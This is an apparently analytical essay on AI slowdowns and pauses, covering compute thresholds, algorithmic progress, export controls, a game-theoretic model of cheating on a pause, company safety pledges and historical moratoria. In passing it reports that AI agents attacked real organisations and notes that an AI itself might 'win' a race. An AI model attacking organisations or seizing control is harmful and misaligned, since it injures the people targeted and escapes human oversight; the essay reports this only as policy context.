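The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the cost of matching existing capabilities falls. This measure may overstate progress towards an ability no model has yet, because developers would have no stronger model to copy.

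A regulator's workload grows even if its threshold stays the same, because more models cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028. Compute thresholds also miss some ways to make a model more dangerous that take little compute. Ansari notes that further training of an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain it.

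Controls become much harsher if somebody trains a dangerous model. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Peter Barnett (2026) explains that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. (Peter and Matthew Barnett are different people.) The best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a company has deleted every copy. A government that starts with mild limits and reacts only once a dangerous model exists may have to monitor small clusters everywhere. Peter Barnett therefore wants governments to build the means of restraint early. He says that slowing AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it, unless governments accept much less certainty, for example by relying on liability or company reports.

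That exception covers much of what the softer measures do. As training gets cheaper, a voluntary cap covers less of the danger each year unless somebody decides to extend it, but this doesn't lead automatically to monitoring universities. The mechanism therefore shows that protection weakens over time. It would lead to a police state only if governments also chose surveillance over accepting more risk.

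### Replies that answer the mechanism

One reply is that a compute cap may also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test new ideas, a point raised in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Some methods also save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes: the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

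If that is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from a few old ones becoming more useful as training runs grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that methods became about 21,400 times as efficient from 2017 to 2025 as runs grew, but would have become only about 155 times as efficient had runs stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At the slower rate, the compute needed for the same result halves about every 13 months, so a forbidden run would still take about 1,300 chips after five years instead of 130. Governments would have more time before they had to watch small actors, and less need to ban research.

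But the experiments behind these figures used at most 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI notes that they leave out gains from better training data, which it thinks explain much of recent progress. Developers can keep improving their data under a cap. Forethought adds that if training runs keep growing, new methods become easier to discover and harder to suppress. Scale-dependence therefore helps a fixed cap more than one that rises each year, which is the gentler design.

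Enforcement becomes more intrusive every year, so a simpler answer is to limit the length of the pause. In the threefold case, inspectors must look for sites of 3,500 chips to hold back an ability for two years, and sites of 130 to hold it back for five. A reader who replied to Matthew Barnett thought that most of the benefit of pushing for a pause comes from outcomes other than an indefinite pause. Safety researchers would also probably make their easiest discoveries first, so the early years would be the most productive. But if the safety work takes decades, as MIRI fears, ending the pause early gives up most of the protection.

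Pacing can use the same idea by temporarily delaying each new capability. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* would put all frontier companies on a common schedule for training, testing and approval, with market access as the incentive to comply. Regulators could stop restricting older levels of capability as society adapted to them. This works for dangers that people can adapt to, such as cyberattacks that better software can block, but not for a capability that would still be catastrophic after a two-year delay.

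A narrow scope also keeps enforcement from widening, provided the law fixes who is covered. For example, a law might apply only to training runs above 10^26 FLOP and forbid the agency from lowering that threshold. The agency then couldn't extend its reach to universities, but a dangerous training run might eventually be possible below the threshold.

### Replies that answer only the conclusion

Other replies accept that control gets harder but deny that tyranny follows. The same reader thought people and states would almost certainly abandon a pause rather than accept totalitarianism. Matthew Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, and that governments have grown greatly over two centuries. This shows that repression is common, but not that rival powers would submit to a single repressive authority.

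American history supports both sides. The country banned alcohol in 1920, couldn't stop people making and smuggling it, and repealed the ban in 1933. Its campaign against illegal drugs has lasted more than half a century, with hundreds of thousands of arrests a year, and drugs are still widely available. A government can therefore enforce a rule harshly for decades without either giving up or becoming totalitarian. An AI slowdown that ended this way would involve considerable coercion and still provide poor protection. If governments gave up instead, as the United States did with alcohol, they would avoid tyranny, but the slowdown would have failed.

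Supporters can also write safeguards into the law. With an expiry date, legislators must vote again to continue the slowdown, and independent courts or auditors can check how officials use their powers. These safeguards address abuse and permanence, but they don't address the falling threshold for dangerous training because they don't make that training more expensive.

Expiry dates have a mixed record. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, ended on schedule ten years later. The Patriot Act, passed in 2001, had 16 surveillance provisions due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 permanent and kept renewing another, Section 215, which the government used to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. A secret court had approved the programme, and the public learned of it only from a leak in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had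 never authorised such mass collection, and Congress ended it that year. The provision lapsed in 2020.

In that case an expiry date, a limited legal power and a supervising court all failed for years, although the expiry date eventually helped reformers. An AI slowdown would be less likely to become a permanent ban by accident, because the companies it restricts are rich and would lobby hard to let the rules expire. That lobbying would also make it easier to end a slowdown too early. Secret inspections would be more worrying, since outsiders can't challenge an abuse they don't know about. Regular public reports on how many sites inspectors searched, and under what authority, would help without revealing companies' methods.

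### Why slowing at home seems to need export controls

Even a slowdown with excellent safeguards at home may rely on coercion abroad. Political support for slowing would fade if the American lead over China shrank, so Amodei's plan protects that lead with export controls.

Advocates of an enforced halt, including MIRI, also want export controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists them among the ways to stop training above a critical size. Peter Barnett's reason for supporting them doesn't depend on beating China. He argues that governments can track new chips more easily while few firms make them, and he would let chipmaking equipment spread only to countries likely to accept inspections later. On this view, controls today could reduce the need for more intrusive searches in future.

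The main American controls date from October 2022, when the government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The government was worried mainly about China's military and would probably keep some controls even if nobody wanted an AI slowdown. A slowdown plan is therefore responsible only for the extra hostility caused by the controls it adds or prolongs.

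China has retaliated several times. It complained to the World Trade Organization in 2022, and in 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron. It also began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024, the day after the United States tightened its controls, China banned sales of both metals to American buyers. In autumn 2025, the United States extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, and President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend these measures for a year.

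These disputes also involved tariffs and older grievances, so it is hard to say how much damage the chip controls did on their own. The controls clearly gave China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, which it was already subsidising heavily. A stronger Chinese industry would weaken American leverage over chip design. But the 2025 truce shows that both sides can retreat from an escalation when it becomes expensive, which is much harder after an air strike.

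### Do they make war more likely?

The standard warning about cutting off a rival's supplies is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941, which followed Japan's occupation of southern Indochina. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States and had perhaps two years' worth in reserve. Its leaders decided to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia before the reserve ran out, and attacked Pearl Harbor in December. Losing access to chips is less urgent than losing oil because computers don't use chips up, and China can make some of its own. But a government that thought its rival was months from a decisive AI system might feel similar time pressure.

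Restricting chips carries an additional danger because Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced ones. A war there would probably stop production, and if China can't buy those chips, it has less to lose from such a war than the United States does. But China still buys many less advanced chips from Taiwan, and a government thinking about invasion would weigh many other considerations.

The Cold War is more reassuring. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. The restrictions didn't lead to war, and may have made one less likely by limiting Soviet military power. Chip controls could help in the same way. They might also lower the risk of a reckless race if they gave American companies enough of a lead to slow down and China could see that the slowdown was real.

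These cases are inconclusive, but judging by CoCom, stable controls with a clear military purpose probably add little to the risk of war. Controls that tighten suddenly just as AI starts to look decisive seem much more dangerous, and a slowdown plan that depends on keeping a lead may require them. The United States could reduce this risk by saying in advance what would end the controls. *Pause For Thought* records an idea from the 2023 debate to restrict chip exports only to countries that refuse to cooperate with AI regulation. China could then regain access by accepting the same limits and inspections as American companies. It would have no such reason to cooperate if the controls were meant to keep it permanently behind.

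## Whether unenforced limits survive competition

China would have a reason to accept the same limits as American companies only if it expected both sides to keep them. Many people think nobody will keep a limit that carries no penalty, because anyone who did would fall behind competitors who didn't.

### The temptation to cheat

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts invented numbers on the problem. A leading country and a follower each decide whether to pause AI development or advance. Survival is worth 1 to each of them, and control of advanced AI is worth another 4, which they share equally if they make the same choice. A catastrophe would destroy all of this value. Its probability is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. A country that advances alone therefore gets

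0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

The table gives the leader's payoff first in each cell.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. So both advance and each gets 1.0, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

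The result can change if the countries face this choice repeatedly and can see what the other is doing. Suppose they choose once a year, and each pauses until the other cheats and then races for good. A cheater gains 0.7 in the first year and loses 1.5 in every year after that. Pausing is the better choice if the chance that the game continues for another year is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. If a cheater can stay hidden for three years, the chance has to be at least 68% each year. Nobody has to impose a fine or bomb a data centre, because a cheater's only punishment is that the other side stops pausing too. But each side has to detect cheating soon enough for that loss to outweigh the gain.

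### If the winner ends the game

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, objects that AI competition may not have enough rounds for the threat of retaliation to deter cheating. Past some level of capability, a developer could improve so quickly that its rivals give up, leaving nobody to punish it in the next round. The essay adds that a country can't use nuclear weapons secretly, whereas an AI research programme could look like ordinary safety work until it crossed that decisive level. It argues that a government that can't estimate the chance of this will fear permanent defeat more than getting caught.

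One commenter replied that the winner might be the AI, in which case the cheater loses too. Under Gan's payoffs, a country that thinks advancing alone carries more than a 34% chance of catastrophe gets less than 2.5 by cheating and prefers to pause as long as the other does. The essay's author answered that the countries most likely to cheat are the ones that worry least about safety. This is a serious problem because a government that puts the risk at 20% can undo the restraint of one that puts it at 50%.

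The essay is right that repeated play can't restrain someone who wins before anyone reacts, but it gives little reason to think a cheater could win unnoticed. Much depends on how long a secret programme needs to succeed and how quickly the other side can find it.

### Why a leader who stops stays ahead for a while

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out how long a secret programme would need. In the model, the follower advances in two ways, through its own research and through *diffusion*, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered:

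follower's progress = own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

Suppose the leader is 60 points ahead on some scale of capability and both countries gain 10 points a month, so the lead is six months. The follower gets two of its 10 points from its own research and eight from diffusion. If the leader now stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy. Once it has halved the gap, diffusion brings it only four points a month, and by the end it has little more than the two points from its own research. If *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, then

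catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ* = ln 5 ÷ (8/60) ≈ 12 months

The follower needs about a year, although the leader is six months ahead. It would need only six months if it relied entirely on its own research.

Gan's full model also lets research speed up as AI improves. Gan takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculates that diffusion would have to account for 81% of the follower's initial progress to be consistent with both figures. Nobody has measured that share directly.

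### Why agreements weaken with time

When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but each keeps adding chips. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only once a year because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore catches up faster, which leaves the leader less time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

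A cheater's payoff is 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the leader catches it in time and the race resumes. A 32% chance of getting caught lowers the average payoff to 2.5, the same as pausing honestly. Monitoring must become more intensive to maintain that chance as the time available to catch a cheater shrinks. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than that.

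| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Is the pause still worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9 of the 36-month pause, when a secret programme needs 6.9 months. From then on, the countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring, even though neither has cheated and the visible gap hasn't changed. Gan varies the inputs to see how far this date moves.

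| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is worth it |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth it |
| The leader takes one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. Gan assumes it would cut the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which gives both countries more to lose by cheating. Halving the cost of monitoring covers nearly the whole pause, because after month 31.8 a secret programme couldn't catch up before the scheduled restart anyway.

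The follower catches up sooner when rivals are closer together. If it has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and the pause is never worthwhile unless monitoring gets cheaper. LawAI, which studies AI and law, argues that a close race makes a truce more sensible, because both powers would get transformative AI at about the same time and keep the present balance. Both arguments can hold, since near equals may want a truce more but find it harder to police.

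### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so the dates are not forecasts. Monitoring in the model never produces a false alarm or exposes a secret, though these are two of the main reasons governments resist inspections. The leader's own cheating also always takes 12 months to succeed. If that time shrinks too as compute grows, the pause may stop being worthwhile at month 12.4.

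A more basic assumption is that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes it. Yet in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the full pause while the follower cheats is still the first, at month 39.6, to build AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use the lead to attack.

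Even when the pause holds in the model, deterrence is weak. A government that cheats anyway, through miscalculation or a change of leader, has a 32% chance of getting caught and a 68% chance of success. To cut that chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

Greater fear of AI doesn't necessarily help either. The payoffs are based on a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but Gan's own simulation of a race gives 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race more survivable, and the pause then stays worthwhile only until month 10.4. The commenter's reply on LessWrong overlooks that a country too frightened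 to cheat may also be too frightened to punish cheating.

The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates. If chips pile up during a pause, each side has less time to respond with each passing month, so monitoring that was adequate at first becomes inadequate. Limits on new chips would slow this down but would require stricter controls on factories.

### What happened to the companies' promises

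Companies have tried limits without penalties since Anthropic's first scaling policy in 2023. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, ruled out further development of any model whose risk was still rated "critical" after safeguards. In February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold until it had reduced the risk.

Like Anthropic, some other developers reserved the option to relax their safety commitments if competitors were less careful. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than that developer. xAI published a draft policy in February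 2025 but missed its own deadline for finalizing it.

When Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026, it explained that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

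The new version replaced the promise with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports that outsiders review, and recommendations for the whole industry. It also has an appendix on competitors. Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it believes both that it has a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The company decides whether it is ahead, and the commitment lapses if it stops believing it is. By 8 July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

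*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no company's safety commitments were worth anything. The episode supports the prediction that competition wears down unenforced promises, since Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise. But the promise lasted 29 months, and Anthropic never had to pause in that time, so we don't know whether it would have.

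Nine months after withdrawing the promise, Anthropic delayed its next training run anyway, and by then OpenAI had stopped training twice. Some restraint therefore survived, even though competition had ended the written commitment. But these delays were short, and they followed a summer in which AI agents had attacked real organisations, so the companies also had their own reasons to be careful.

Conditional restraint makes cooperation possible in the repeated game, so a clause that makes a company's restraint depend on its rivals isn't necessarily a weakness. But a company that loosens its rules when a rival does also has to tighten them when a rival does, and it needs some way to see what the rival is doing. Most of the clauses in the 2025 policies dealt mainly with loosening.

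### Three earlier moratoria

Scientists and governments have paused risky work before, with little or no punishment for anyone who continued.

| Moratorium | Duration | Who complied | How others could check | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 to February 1975 | Apparently every laboratory concerned, in several countries | No inspections; colleagues, journals and funders would probably have noticed | Scientists agreed on safety rules |
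| Nuclear tests | November 1958 to September 1961 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, but not France | Seismographs and air samples, without on-site inspections | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| US funding for gain-of-function research | October 2014 to December 2017 | Researchers with federal grants | The funding agency reviewed their projects | The government introduced a review procedure |

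The recombinant DNA pause began when a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The field was small, most of the work depended on public money, and the scientists expected permission soon. About seven months later, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. Compliance became less reliable once commercial rewards were closer. In 1977, during the race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the authorities had not yet certified as safe. They said they later destroyed the material.

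The nuclear moratorium is the closest parallel to a pause between the United States and China. The three powers stopped testing while they negotiated a treaty, and each could detect the others' large explosions from a distance. They couldn't reliably detect small underground ones, and American scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out a few dozen experiments with tiny nuclear yields. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but it didn't. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

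The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, after months of secret preparation. Within two months it had set off the largest bomb in history. The United States restarted underground tests within two weeks of the Soviet resumption but needed until April 1962 to begin a large series of atmospheric tests. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year.

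The moratorium held for 34 months without penalties, which is impressive for two nuclear rivals. It ended much as in Gan's model, with one side preparing in secret and the other needing time to respond. The delay did the United States little lasting harm because it already had thousands of warheads and no test could have won the Cold War. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, the same delay would be far more dangerous. Even so, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in 1963 that banned tests everywhere except underground, where they were hardest to verify.

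The gain-of-function pause covered experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lasted 38 months because the US government controlled the funding, and withholding funding is a kind of penalty. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later let 10 of them continue. The government could only ask privately funded scientists to join, and it had no authority over work that other countries funded. People still argue about whether American-funded research on coronaviruses in Wuhan fell within the definition. Trying to separate AI safety research from capabilities research will lead to similar arguments.

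None of these pauses held back an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but they show that restraint without penalties can last for months or years when the participants are few and can see one another's work. In two of the three cases, the pause ended because agreed rules were ready to replace it, so work resumed under those rules instead of in a rush.

### How far can the leader slow down?

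Amodei applies the same logic of competition to countries. In his September essay, he argued that democracies can slow AI only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). If they slowed more, China would pull ahead, and he fears it would then neglect safety or dominate democracies militarily. In an earlier ChinaTalk interview, he called the argument that China would overtake a slower America "absolutely correct".

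The size of the lead depends partly on what people measure.

| Source | Estimate of the American lead |
|---|---|
| MIRI | The nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused |
| Amodei | Rarely more than six to 12 months |
| AI Futures Project, as used by Gan | Four to eight months, with about 12 months needed to catch up |
| Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* | A few months in research, but several years in compute |

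Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, thinks the lead in compute matters more. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American company could therefore match its counterpart's pace with less than a third of its own chips, and use the rest for safety work and serving customers. American companies could lose their few months' lead and then keep level while working well below full speed.

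This argument would fail if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies stayed divided, or if it got many more chips from abroad. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* cites an analysis in which Huawei has only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But it also reports Anthropic's view that Chinese companies stay close to the frontier with smuggled chips, foreign data centres and copied American models. Theft could erase the research lead very quickly, so Parrack counts better security as one of the main uses for the time that pacing would provide.

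Amodei's rule also treats China's speed as independent of America's. If much of China's progress comes from American discoveries, an American slowdown would also slow China. In Gan's model, a leader six months ahead could stop for 12 months before the follower overtook it. A leader that only slowed down could stay ahead indefinitely, though with a shrinking safety margin, as long as it moved at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. The rule is therefore probably too strict about how far the leader can slow down, although nobody knows by how much.

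Bauschard broadly accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but doubts that a "lead in AI" means much without more detail. A better benchmark score matters militarily only if it gives one country an advantage that the other can't counter and that lasts long enough to use. Drones also need factories, minerals and trained crews. Bauschard also notes that an overwhelming American lead could frighten China into acting, for example against Taiwan, before the lead became permanent.

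Protecting the lead makes a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In Gan's example, the follower also gains less from cooperating if the leader would keep 55% of control over advanced AI instead of half, and the pause stops being worthwhile at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. At 60%, it lasts less than three months. Salib proposes that the United States be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal, but this would add a penalty to a limit that was supposed to work without one.

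### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical, though the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the name President Trump prefers. The next round of talks was due in November. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

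Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. The leaders also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

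Nothing they announced limits how either country trains AI. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* suggests why these measures were easier to agree on. It argues that a conditional pause fails because neither government can confirm that the other has stopped. Crisis hotlines and human control over lethal force need less trust, because a country benefits from them whatever its rival does. For example, an army is the first to be endangered if its own machines escalate a conflict.

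The incident channel could still help a later pause, since it would let a government ask about suspicious activity before deciding whether to restart. In Gan's example, each month of delay in responding to cheating shortens the useful life of the pause by about four months. But the channel can save that time only if both governments answer honestly, and in 1961 the Soviet Union was still negotiating while it prepared its tests.

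## How much risk reduction the softer measures give up

Companies and governments could keep every unenforced limit they agree on and still gain too little time to matter. Advocates of an enforced halt think softer measures give up most of what a pause would achieve. To test the word "most", divide the risk that a softer measure removes by the risk that a halt removes:

share kept = risk removed by the softer measure ÷ risk removed by an enforced halt

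In the earlier example that weighed AI risk against enforcement hazard, a halt removed seven percentage points of AI risk and a softer measure removed three, or 43% as much. The critics would be right that the softer measure gave up most of the risk reduction, but not if it had removed four points, or 57% as much.

The share of a halt's risk reduction that a softer measure keeps depends on how much time the measure gains, how well people use that time, and how many developers it covers. Suppose a halt delays dangerous AI by ten years and a softer measure delays it by two. If safety work in those two years is three times as productive as in an average year of the halt, it achieves 60% as much as the work done during the halt. If the measure covers developers who account for 80% of the danger, it keeps 48% of the halt's risk reduction.

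### How much time a slowdown gains

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, but several cluster around threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), for example, reaches that figure from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Together, the two trends multiply effective training by 15 each year. A thousandfold gain then takes

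ln 1,000 ÷ ln(5 × 3) ≈ 2.6 years

If governments froze training compute at today's level and methods kept improving at the same rate, it would take

ln 1,000 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years

The freeze delays the thousandfold gain by 3.7 years. A softer measure might let compute double each year. The gain would then take 3.9 years, a delay of about 16 months, or roughly a third of the delay from the freeze. If compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the gain would take 2.8 years without a freeze, and the freeze would delay it by 3.5 years.

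The benefit of a slowdown doesn't include delays that would have happened anyway. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and training runs can't outgrow the chip supply forever. If training compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, a freeze would gain 2.9 years. The leading companies show little sign of slowing to that rate yet. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as it did a year earlier.

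AI assistance shrinks these gains because it speeds up algorithmic progress, which a compute limit doesn't restrict. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain takes at three rates of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly improvement in methods | No limit | Compute doubles each year | Compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 6.3 years |
| Ninefold | 1.8 years | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |
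| 45-fold | 1.3 years | 1.5 years | 1.8 years |

As methods speed up, the gain from limiting compute to a doubling falls from 16 months to seven and then three, while the gain from a complete freeze falls from 3.7 years to about six months.

The faster rates follow from the doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic. If better methods explained all of the speed-up, they would have to improve 45-fold a year, because 5 × 45 equals 15 × 15. On METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times the previous pace, methods would have to improve about ninefold a year. These conversions assume that multiplying effective training by a given factor always adds the same amount of capability, which is only roughly true.

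The pace could rise further. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that millions of automated researchers may still struggle to divide up their work and recombine the results. That could delay an explosive takeoff even after AI has automated research.

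### Would a compute limit slow methods too?

The table assumes that a compute limit has no effect on algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes nearly the opposite, that better methods come from experiments and experiments need compute. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast.

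They also sketch a version in which progress depends on researchers as well as compute. With their estimates for that version and fivefold compute growth, a complete freeze would eventually cut progress to about an eighth of its normal speed, and a thousandfold gain would take 23 years. This assumes that research labour grows only as fast as OpenAI's staff, about 1.6-fold a year. If AI agents made it grow tenfold a year, the same formula implies that the thousandfold gain would take less than five years. The model explicitly rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, so it is least reliable in that situation, which is the one that worries people most.

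The history of AI research gives mixed evidence. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by MIRI's Peter Barnett, examines 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with only eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no training compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett concludes that a compute cap alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He counts only published experiments, which understates the compute used because it leaves out failures, though researchers under a cap would also waste less compute.

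Half of the innovations may account for much less than half of the progress, because the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, as a University of Chicago team found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. If a freeze blocked those advances and halved the pace of algorithmic progress, a thousandfold gain would take 12.6 years instead of 6.3.

A single research idea could also erase much of the gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. This is one reason MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as chips.

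A cap could also look like a pause without slowing AI progress much. For example, developers might build systems from several smaller models and keep capabilities growing at 95% of their old pace. A thousandfold gain would then arrive only seven weeks late, while the public and perhaps the government believed the danger was under control.

### How much a perplexity limit would leave untouched

A limit on perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in November, would hold back pretraining but allow companies to keep improving their models afterwards. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue. The study, published on 30 November 2026, covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. (Anyone can download an open-weight model, so outsiders can measure its perplexity themselves.)

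Ivanov measured each underlying model's perplexity on text and code newer than its training data, and adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens. He then used the perplexity and the release date to predict the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. Therefore

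6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%

Ivanov gives a 95% interval of 35% to 75% of normal speed. If the result applied to the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. An advance that would normally take two years would take 3.8 years. The delay would be only eight months at 75% of normal speed, and 3.7 years at 35%.

Nineteen models are a small sample, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Anthropic's Kaplan predicted a shift to reinforcement learning, which would probably raise the 52%. The frontier on Epoch's index gives some indication of how much companies could gain. It has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six a year for models without that extra training.

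The estimate may also be biased in the other direction, because some open-weight developers train on the outputs of stronger closed models, so part of their progress at fixed perplexity may depend on frontier progress that the limit would slow. Even so, Ivanov's estimate is the best available evidence that this kind of limit would slow progress substantially but fall well short of halting it.

### Turning time into risk

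Extra time lowers the risk only if people use it to make AI safer. Amodei expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly, but gives no figure. Scher and colleagues think the work may take decades. They also say that solving alignment wouldn't be enough, because governments would need years to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

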